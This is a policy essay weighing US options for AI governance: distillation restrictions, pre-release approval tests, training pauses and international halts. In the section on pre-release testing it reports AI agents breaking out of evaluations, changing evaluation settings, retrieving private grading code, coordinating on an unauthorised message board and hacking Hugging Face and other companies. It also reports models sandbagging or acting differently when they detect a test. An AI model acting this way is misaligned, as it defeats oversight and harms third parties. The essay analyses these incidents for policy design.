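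Identity checks would make new accounts more expensive to create. But a passport or company registration shows who opened an account, not who will read the answers. A Chinese company could pay a firm in a third country to pass the checks and forward its questions. Checks would work much better on account holders with something to lose, such as large businesses that could be prosecuted for reselling access. Small anonymous resellers would be harder to deter. Osmonbekov (2026) adds that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so the government might need new powers to punish it.

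Honest users bear much of the burden. Suppose a company has 100 million honest users and 25,000 copying accounts, and its software flags 90% of the copiers and 0.1% of the honest users. It will flag 22,500 copiers and 100,000 honest users, so more than four in five flagged users will be honest. Investigating clusters of accounts together should lower that share, and a company could ask flagged users for identification instead of banning them.

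The September advisory's more troubling recommendation is to subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive. A copier who doesn't notice will train on bad data. But as The Next Web points out, an innocent customer who triggers the system would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that writes party invitations, but not for one that a hospital relies on. Hiding a model's full reasoning is a gentler defence, although *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned a fair amount from summaries.

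Restrictions also have a commercial cost. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the cheapest capable models are often not American, and that European buyers have noticed. A European company that has to prove its identity, wait for a licence or worry about another sudden shutdown has one more reason to choose a Chinese model.

### A large effect that changes nothing

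Let *t* be the number of months by which copying shortens China's lag, *v* the value of a month's lead to the United States, *e* the share of copying's effect that a restriction would remove, and *K* the restriction's cost to legitimate users and the companies that serve them. Then:

**Value of restricting access = e × t × v − K**

Most of the public argument is about *t*, but if *e* is zero, the restriction only imposes its cost, however much time copying is worth. With invented values of $2 billion for *v* and $3 billion for *K*, a restriction that removed 5% of the effect would pay for itself only if copying were worth 30 months, several times the measured lag. If copying is worth six months, the restriction has to remove a quarter of the effect to break even. At one month, even a perfect restriction costs more than it saves.

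Blocking most requests may also leave much of the benefit intact. In 2024, according to Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a training set for one of Alibaba's large models. If Anthropic had blocked 99.9% of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, 28,800 would still have got through, nearly six times the number of o1 answers used in Shanghai. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that using such answers is attractive because a company pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

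Some ways of copying a model need steadier access to it than others. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, which takes a separate request for each answer. Blocking most of those requests would interrupt the training. Restricting access might therefore hinder such methods but barely affect others.

Chinese companies could also distill from open models. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that these are now good enough to serve as teachers, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT. The advisory lists gpt-oss-20b as one of Moonshot's sources, and no limit on foreign accounts could have kept Moonshot from using it, because OpenAI had published its weights.

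### Testing a restriction before imposing it

Measuring how much worse a Chinese company's model would be under the restriction would settle the choice. Researchers could estimate this by giving the same extra training budget to three copies of a large model that had not learned from American systems. The first copy would learn only from its own successes and from open models. The second would also learn from whatever answers testers could collect from American companies through resellers and false accounts, with the proposed checks switched on. The third would have unlimited answers from American models. A trial of the checks on real customers would show how many honest people they turned away.

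Suppose the first copy scored 50 on a private test, the third scored 60, and Chinese models were improving by two points a month. Copying would be worth five months of progress. If the second copy scored 58, the checks would have removed only one of those months. On the invented figures above, that is worth $2 billion, less than the checks' $3 billion cost, so the government should not impose them. If the second copy scored 52, the checks would have removed four months, worth $8 billion, and the government should impose them.

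## Government approval before a model is released

In June, the Commerce Department cut off access to two Claude models that Anthropic had already released. Several members of Congress now want the government to check the most capable models before release and to be able to block them. That power is worth having if tests can find dangerous abilities, rarely lead the government to block safe models, and take place before most of the harm occurs.

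### Who would test and who could say no

In late 2026, members of Congress introduced, revised or circulated three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, first introduced in July, and two Democrats and a Republican circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the government much less power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

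| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every covered model needs approval | The government, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
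| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government, if it can show a court that the risk exists |

The last two columns matter most when the evidence is unclear. In that case, a licensing system keeps the model off the market because the developer has to satisfy the regulator, whereas Anthropic's draft allows its release because the government has to satisfy a judge. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE draft's Republican sponsor, puts the burden on developers, who "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

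A standard also needs a baseline. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) excludes from catastrophic risk the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This test measures marginal uplift against a fixed baseline of non-AI sources, so small increases from one release to the next could not add up unnoticed.

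Senate leaders have separately been negotiating a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe products, Rozen (2026) reported in September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

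The argument for private evaluators is that the government has too few staff. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers and private evaluators would have to start from scratch. An evaluator that depends on developers for its fees also has a reason not to issue too many warnings, which is the main argument for licensing evaluators.

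The federal government already does something close to approving releases. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. But in a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complained that companies' commitments to openness were still voluntary. A new law would therefore be a smaller change than it sounds, adding clear powers and a right of appeal to an existing practice.

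### Dangerous abilities that tests miss

A test can miss a dangerous ability that appears only when the model has better tools, longer reasoning or further training. An attacker with months to work may find a combination that a regulator's staff missed in two weeks. OpenAI tried to address this with gpt-oss by training the model to be as dangerous as possible before testing it. Few evaluators could do that without the developer's help, so they would probably miss a lot if the law gave them only ordinary customer access.

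The other cause is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Test questions often look artificial, with tidy problems, invented companies and no real user, and models' training data includes a great deal about how people test AI. A model that behaves more cautiously when a question looks like a test will seem safer than it is. It may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

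A test score means little if the model being tested can change how the test works. Events later in 2026 made this risk harder to dismiss. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents went on to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

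*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic models that had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. They behaved recklessly, perhaps partly because they thought nothing was at stake. Testers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being watched. Both problems make a model's behavior in a test weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

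More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. If one test misses 40% of dangerous models and a second, unrelated test also misses 40%, together they miss 16%. But if both miss the same models because those models can detect tests, the second adds nothing. Evaluators could get more varied evidence by watching how a company's own staff use a model for ordinary work, where there is no test to detect, though this requires that staff already be using the model. The SAFE draft's government evaluators would be well placed to do this. So would independent monitors inside companies, an idea that Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called one of the most promising suggestions.

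### Safe models that tests would block

Tests can also raise false alarms. Let *p* again be the chance that a model is dangerous, *B* the value of stopping a dangerous one and *c* the cost of testing. *D* is the cost of blocking a safe model. The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe ones they flag. If the regulator blocks every model that the tests flag, then for each model:

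**Value of approval = p × hit rate × B − (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × D − c**

Suppose tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that stopping a dangerous model is worth $1 billion, blocking a safe one for three months costs $200 million, and each test costs $2 million. The table shows what happens to 1,000 models.

| Dangerous models among 1,000 | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Chance that a blocked model is dangerous | Total value |
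|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | $224 billion |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | $60 billion |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | −$14 billion |

The tests are equally accurate in every row, but when dangerous models are rare, nearly all the alarms are false. Requiring approval breaks even when about 27 in 1,000 models are dangerous. If stopping one were worth $5 billion, the break-even number would fall to between five and six.

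The bottom row also shows how much the legal standard matters. An alarming test result there leaves only a 7% chance that the model is dangerous. A regulator with licensing powers might well refuse approval anyway, but a judge seems unlikely to call the risk imminent. With the same tests, the MONITOR Act could therefore block far too many models, while Anthropic's draft could block almost none.

A regulator could do better than either by running a second test on flagged models and blocking only those that fail both. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, the regulator would catch 64% of dangerous models and block only 1% of safe ones. The bottom row would then show a gain of about $2 billion instead of a loss of $14 billion. In practice some errors would overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

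Correcting false alarms quickly helps as much as having fewer of them. The June shutdown was a false alarm if Anthropic's account is right, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. At the daily cost assumed in the table, a false alarm lasting 18 days costs $40 million instead of $200 million. That lowers the break-even number from 27 dangerous models in 1,000 to between seven and eight, the same improvement as cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2%. Even if lawmakers can't make the tests more accurate, they can set a deadline for deciding appeals.

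Waiting for a test could cost more than failing one. If every safe model waited two weeks in a queue, the delay would cost $31 million per model at the same daily rate, and the benefits of approval would exceed its costs only if more than 6% of models were dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology says the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Evaluators who work inside a company could avoid most of the queue by testing while the developer finishes the model, but after years of sharing an office with the developer, they may become reluctant to delay its product.

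Requiring approval before release is most valuable when nobody can undo the release. A company can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, so an emergency power to stop a model after release would prevent some of the same harm without making every developer wait. That power couldn't reverse a theft or an attack that had already happened, and it would do almost nothing about open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. A government that was unsure about approval could therefore require it only for open-weight releases, though an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

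### Harm before release

The incidents that persuaded many in Congress to act happened during testing. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

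Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. A set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it in those four cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar events, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

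Requiring approval at release would not have prevented these incidents, because companies can test a model before they apply to release it and continue testing it after it is approved. An approval law could make such incidents more common by requiring more tests of dangerous abilities, including hacking. Any such law should therefore include security rules for the tests that developers and evaluators run.

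The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had this kind of incident in mind. In July, Rep. Trahan's office announced the bill with a quote from a supporter who said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The version announced then would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government would learn about a problem from these reports, but the reporting requirement would not stop a company from using the model.

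The SAFE draft goes further by having government evaluators test a model before the company deploys it internally as well as before release, which ARI's letter had also asked Congress to require. This might not have prevented the summer's break-ins, since they happened during tests, but an evaluator on site might have noticed that a supposedly closed system was connected to the internet. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could bring a claim under such a rule even if the model that attacked it was never sold. The threat of such claims would also give companies a reason to secure their tests without waiting for an inspector.

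How much harm could occur before release depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon usually needs access to a released model, so an approval requirement can act before the harm occurs. A model that escapes its developer's control can do damage before anyone outside has used it. In the example above, if half of the harm from dangerous models came before release, approval could prevent only the other half, and the break-even number would rise from 27 dangerous models in 1,000 to about 52. If nine-tenths came before release, it would rise to 220. Requiring approval might also lead companies to keep their strongest models for their own staff, which would deny the public the models' benefits without removing the internal risk.

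The SAFE draft has a serious timing problem. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months. If open-weight developers are three to seven months behind, they should match today's best closed models well before then. For models released in the meantime, the emergency powers and the administration's informal actions will matter more than the new tests.

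### Measuring the testers

Nobody appears to have published how often the evaluators these bills would rely on detect abilities a model has, or how often they raise false alarms. A second check may expose a false alarm, but a missed ability can stay hidden until somebody uses it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench policies that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. California addresses this by making companies disclose evidence about their models and letting public bodies check it. This is useful, but a company can't disclose an ability that it failed to find.

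The government could test how well evaluators detect hidden abilities. It could prepare 150 versions of a capable model and train 50 of them to have a particular ability but hide it during tests. The ability could be a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, such as solving an unusual kind of puzzle. Evaluators would then try to identify the versions with the hidden ability, given their usual time and access. Planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the government should use several ways of hiding them. If a team raised no false alarms on the other 100 versions, it could be fairly confident that its true false-alarm rate was below about 3%.

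At the costs in the table, an official who thinks one model in 100 is dangerous should support approval if the evaluators find 80% of the hidden abilities and wrongly flag fewer than 3% of the clean versions. If the evaluators find only 20%, the tests cost as much as they save even with no false alarms, and the same official should prefer liability, secure testing and emergency powers. Someone who thinks one model in ten is dangerous could accept a false-alarm rate of up to 43% if the evaluators find 80% of the hidden abilities, so a modest improvement in the tests would not change their choice.

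## Delaying the training of more capable models

A rule about releases still lets a company train a dangerous model and use it internally. Postponing the training prevents that during the delay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced such a delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

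In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even twice that would be less than a week.

### Where the other 39 days go

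The AI Futures Project forecasts progress with a model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. According to ronbodkin (2026), who adapts the model in *AI Takeoff*, it assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year, nearly tripling, however fast AI progresses. It also assumes that AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

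ronbodkin doubts that all of this judgement will improve so quickly, because it is hard to check whether a good experimental result will prove useful in the real world. When that part of taste improves by only half a standard deviation a year, ronbodkin's version puts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

Those dates are 20 months apart, but the estimated delay could still be about right, because it is the difference between the dates with and without the pause. An error that moves both dates equally cancels out. An error about what continues during the pause does not cancel out, and Lifland's estimate assumes that other research carries on. In simplified form:

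**Delay in dangerous capabilities = length of pause × share of progress that stops × share of the loss never recovered**

Very different assumptions can lead to the same estimate of the delay. If 10% of progress depends on the new pretraining run and Anthropic eventually recovers 40% of what it loses, the delay is 2.5 days. The delay is also 2.5 days if 50% of progress depends on the run and Anthropic recovers 88% of the loss.

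The evidence is mixed on how much AI progress depends on new pretraining. OpenAI's loss record shows pretraining speeding up sharply this year, but o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's researchers still have that help during the delay.

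Anthropic can also make up part of the delay later. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that continuing smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. A company can't store unused chip time, but if it starts later, it has more chips and better methods. If compute grows by 180% a year and efficiency doubles every year, a training run that would take 90 days starting in November would take about 74 days starting six weeks later. Anthropic would recover 16 of the 42 days, and its next model would arrive almost four weeks late. Dangerous capabilities might arrive only a few days late if Anthropic can reach them by improving the models it already has.

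A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would delay nothing. Outsiders can't rule this out without records of how Anthropic used its chips.

METR, which has already examined Anthropic's internal data, could measure how much the pause delays progress. The effect should appear some months from now, in the weeks when Anthropic would have had the new model without the pause. If its existing models keep improving at 90% of the usual rate in those weeks, the pause will have delayed progress by about four days, not counting any later catch-up. If the rate falls by half, the delay will be three weeks, and postponing pretraining will look like a much better way to slow down.

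### A short wait that repeats

The AI Futures Project expects the 14-day wait to achieve more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait applies to every new frontier model. Each model starts helping with research two weeks later, which delays its successor, and the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is still limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

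Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock, who all used the AI Futures Project's modelling.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
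| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, even if six more generations of Claude come before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and by Gould and Bostock's estimate the real delay would be less than half of that. Amodei himself argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months.

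### Whether rivals slow down

If Anthropic is ahead, its pause gives the world extra time equal to the resulting delay or the next company's lag, whichever is shorter. With a rival several weeks behind, a delay of two or three days gives the world the full two or three days. But if Anthropic stopped for a year and a rival was three months behind, the world would gain only three months. If Anthropic isn't ahead, its pause gains the world nothing unless the leader slows down too.

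Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. He says that when a few recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it.

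There is little evidence yet that this works for slowing down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But it did so after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence had suggested that its next model might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. Meanwhile, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the day before Amodei's announcement. Amodei's view would be easier to believe if a large rival postponed a major run in 2027 without an incident to prompt it.

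A long pause could also make things worse by giving a less careful developer the lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines that fast development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and 60% if a rival does. If a long pause would raise Anthropic's figure to 85%, it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20%. Someone who thinks Anthropic is no safer than its rivals has no such reason to worry about it losing the lead.

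### What Anthropic does with the time

Amodei says the delay is mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from its capabilities teams to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

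The estimate of two to three days leaves out any benefit from better security. Finishing the security work before training begins protects the new model's weights from theft from the start, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But Anthropic could have done some of this work during training, and it could have moved the staff without any delay.

Critics doubt that short delays give researchers enough time to solve the harder problem of alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI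 employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to spend the time they gained on serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

Extra effort on safety might matter more than extra time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more optimistic starting point. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point.

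These results depend on an assumption about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If safety researchers mainly lack chips, a company should give them more chips and needn't delay training. If their experiments have to run one after another, extra chips don't help much, and the researchers need the time a delay would give them. A company could find out which is true by doubling some safety teams' compute for six months and seeing how much more they achieve.

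### A limit on every company

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit the growth of AI capabilities or of the inputs used to produce them. An American company that slowed down under such a limit would not lose its lead to an American rival. The limit could also cover research that companies would continue during a voluntary pause.

Amodei wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on developers to show that each model is safe, because nobody yet knows how to show this convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore make contested judgements under heavy pressure to approve. Westover also thinks a government that waits for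 a model to look dangerous may act too late.

Limits on inputs need fewer judgements. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that no company spend more than 15% of its compute on capabilities research, and that auditors verify how companies use their chips. In the paper's illustration, a company starts at 64%, so it would have to cut that share by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Auditors would have to stop companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety work, since some research serves both purposes.

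Even a limit that covers everyone can be followed by faster progress, because researchers can keep finding better methods during the limit and use them all at once when it ends. Larsen and colleagues argue that this makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would also like to restrict research on better methods, but this is hard to police because some of it needs little computing power. A single H100 could run the largest experiment in Patel and Han's study of pretraining methods in about seven hours.

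An American limit would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and the measured gaps between closed and open models are three to seven months, so a one-year slowdown might erase the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that domestic limits would slow China too, because its companies would have less to copy or steal. If copying saves those companies only a few weeks, having less to copy would slow them very little.

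### Finding a hidden project

An international halt would address competition from foreign rivals if they complied. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. Under this plan, if the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

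Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but said it would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed.

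Inspectors would therefore have to be able to find secret training. A run of 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's figure for today's leading models, would take 100,000 H100s roughly ten months. At a single site, the chips would use about 100 megawatts, and satellites could spot a facility that large. If the chips were spread over 100 sites of about a megawatt each, they would work less efficiently but be much harder to find. The chips with no known owner could probably supply more than one such project.

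Inspectors can enforce a halt by finding a prohibited training project at any time before it finishes. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each month, they would miss a ten-month project about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% if the monthly chance were 20%. But a long halt gets harder to enforce if training methods keep improving. If efficiency doubled every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,000 in five years.

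Before agreeing to a training halt, governments could test whether inspectors can find hidden computing clusters. Each government could hide several clusters of different sizes on its own territory and give foreign inspectors ten months to find them. If the inspectors find 90% of the clusters, including those spread over many small sites, someone who opposes a halt only because they expect China to cheat should support one. If the inspectors find only half, that person should keep opposing a halt and prefer domestic limits short enough to preserve America's lead.

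## Whether disputes over the size and timing of AI risk change these choices

People who want a long halt to training usually think an AI catastrophe is much more likely, or could come much sooner, than their opponents do. To test whether disputes over likelihood and timing also decide the other choices, one can change the answer to one dispute at a time and leave everything else alone.

Three disputes get most of the attention. One is about how likely a catastrophe is. The 250-fold difference that Lohn cites comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The median estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100 ended up at 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among people worried about AI.

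Another dispute is about when AI will outperform human experts. Some leaders of AI companies expect this within about four years, while the median answer in the latest large survey of researchers was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and staff checked it. The third dispute is whether AI will transform the economy within a few years or spread over decades, as electricity did.

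In the table, "reverses" means that someone with middling views on everything else would choose a different option. "Shifts" means that the case for an option gets stronger or weaker, but something else still decides the choice. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in each case.

| Choice | Catastrophe: 0.12% or 20% | Experts outperformed: 2029 or 2047 | Spread: fast or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
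| Publish weights that might help make biological weapons | Shifts | Stays | Stays |
| Withhold weights while defenders fix software | Stays | Stays | Reverses |
| Use training compute to choose models to oversee | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Sell advanced chips to China | Shifts | Reverses | Reverses |
| Restrict foreign access to American models | Shifts | Shifts | Shifts |
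| Require approval before release | Shifts | Shifts | Shifts |
| Limit every company's training for a year | Reverses | Reverses | Shifts |

Only five of the 24 cells are reversals, and four of those are about chips and training limits.

### Arrival dates and chip controls

In the earlier example, chip controls left China with less compute until late 2033 and more after that. An official who most wants an American advantage in 2029 should therefore keep the controls, while one who cares more about 2047 should relax them.

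Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues for relaxing the controls. That conclusion follows reasonably from the premise that superintelligence isn't imminent, but later evidence has weakened the premise. The commentary said in February that scaling seemed to have hit a wall, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen about seven times as fast as before. By the commentary's own reasoning, this is an argument for keeping the controls tight.

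An early date isn't enough to justify the controls, though. In an essay reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman consider the date alongside whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is really racing to the frontier. They conclude that even if superintelligence is achievable, chip controls become "essentially useless" once China has a viable alternative to American hardware.

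A forum post, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, argued that if powerful AI is coming soon, it is already too late for chip policy to matter, and that if powerful AI is far off, the winner will be whoever benefits most from AI. After an exchange with Grunewald, the author conceded that export controls probably would matter. A company can install new chips and train a model on them in a year or two, so chip policy would be too late only if powerful AI arrived at the very earliest dates.

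Slow adoption of AI has much the same effect as its later arrival. If AI outperforms experts in 2029 but armies and companies take 15 years to adopt it, the advantage matters most around 2044, well after the crossover. The exception is a lead that grows inside the laboratory through AI improving AI, because that doesn't depend on adoption by customers.

### Catastrophe, training limits and cheap rules

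Whether to limit training clearly depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a one-year limit on every company would remove a tenth of the risk, and that the loss of benefits during that year would be as bad as a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The limit is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% thinks the limit removes two percentage points of risk, four times the harm from the lost benefits. Someone who puts it at 0.12% thinks the limit removes about a hundredth of a point, and should oppose the limit.

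The expected date can also reverse this choice. A person who expects AI to outperform experts in 2047 might want the same limit in the 2040s, when safety researchers could spend the extra year studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

The dispute doesn't, however, help anyone choose between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. People who put the risk at 20% are mostly worried about systems more capable than today's. The first of those systems will probably take far more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so either threshold would cover them.

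A law that requires only reporting would cost so little that the dispute hardly matters. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. If reporting cost $50,000 a year for each of the 84 models that might lie between the two thresholds by the end of 2028, the total would be $4.2 million a year. GovAI's figures imply a value of about $8 million per life, so the rule would pay for itself if it saved one expected life every two years. A sceptic could easily support the rule because of hacking and biological risks alone.

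### Slow spread and withheld weights

How fast AI spreads can determine whether a developer should publish a model's weights, though people arguing about open weights rarely discuss it. In the earlier example, withholding the weights was worthwhile if the lag was longer than three months. If attackers and ordinary users both adopt new models half as fast, the monthly harm avoided falls from 3 to 1.5 and the monthly benefit lost from 1 to 0.5. The one-off cost stays the same, so the break-even lag doubles to six months. With a lag of four or five months, the developer should therefore withhold the weights if AI spreads at the original rate and publish them if it spreads half as fast.

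Slow adoption also reduces the harm from blocking a safe model. If it halved that harm, an approval requirement would break even at about 15 dangerous models in 1,000 instead of 27. This difference matters less than the accuracy of the tests. Likewise, an early arrival date makes each month's lead over China more valuable, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a restriction on foreign access that fails to stop the copying.

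### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 study suggests that settling the dispute over catastrophe before choosing policies would take a long time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours over eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, often one-to-one on video calls.

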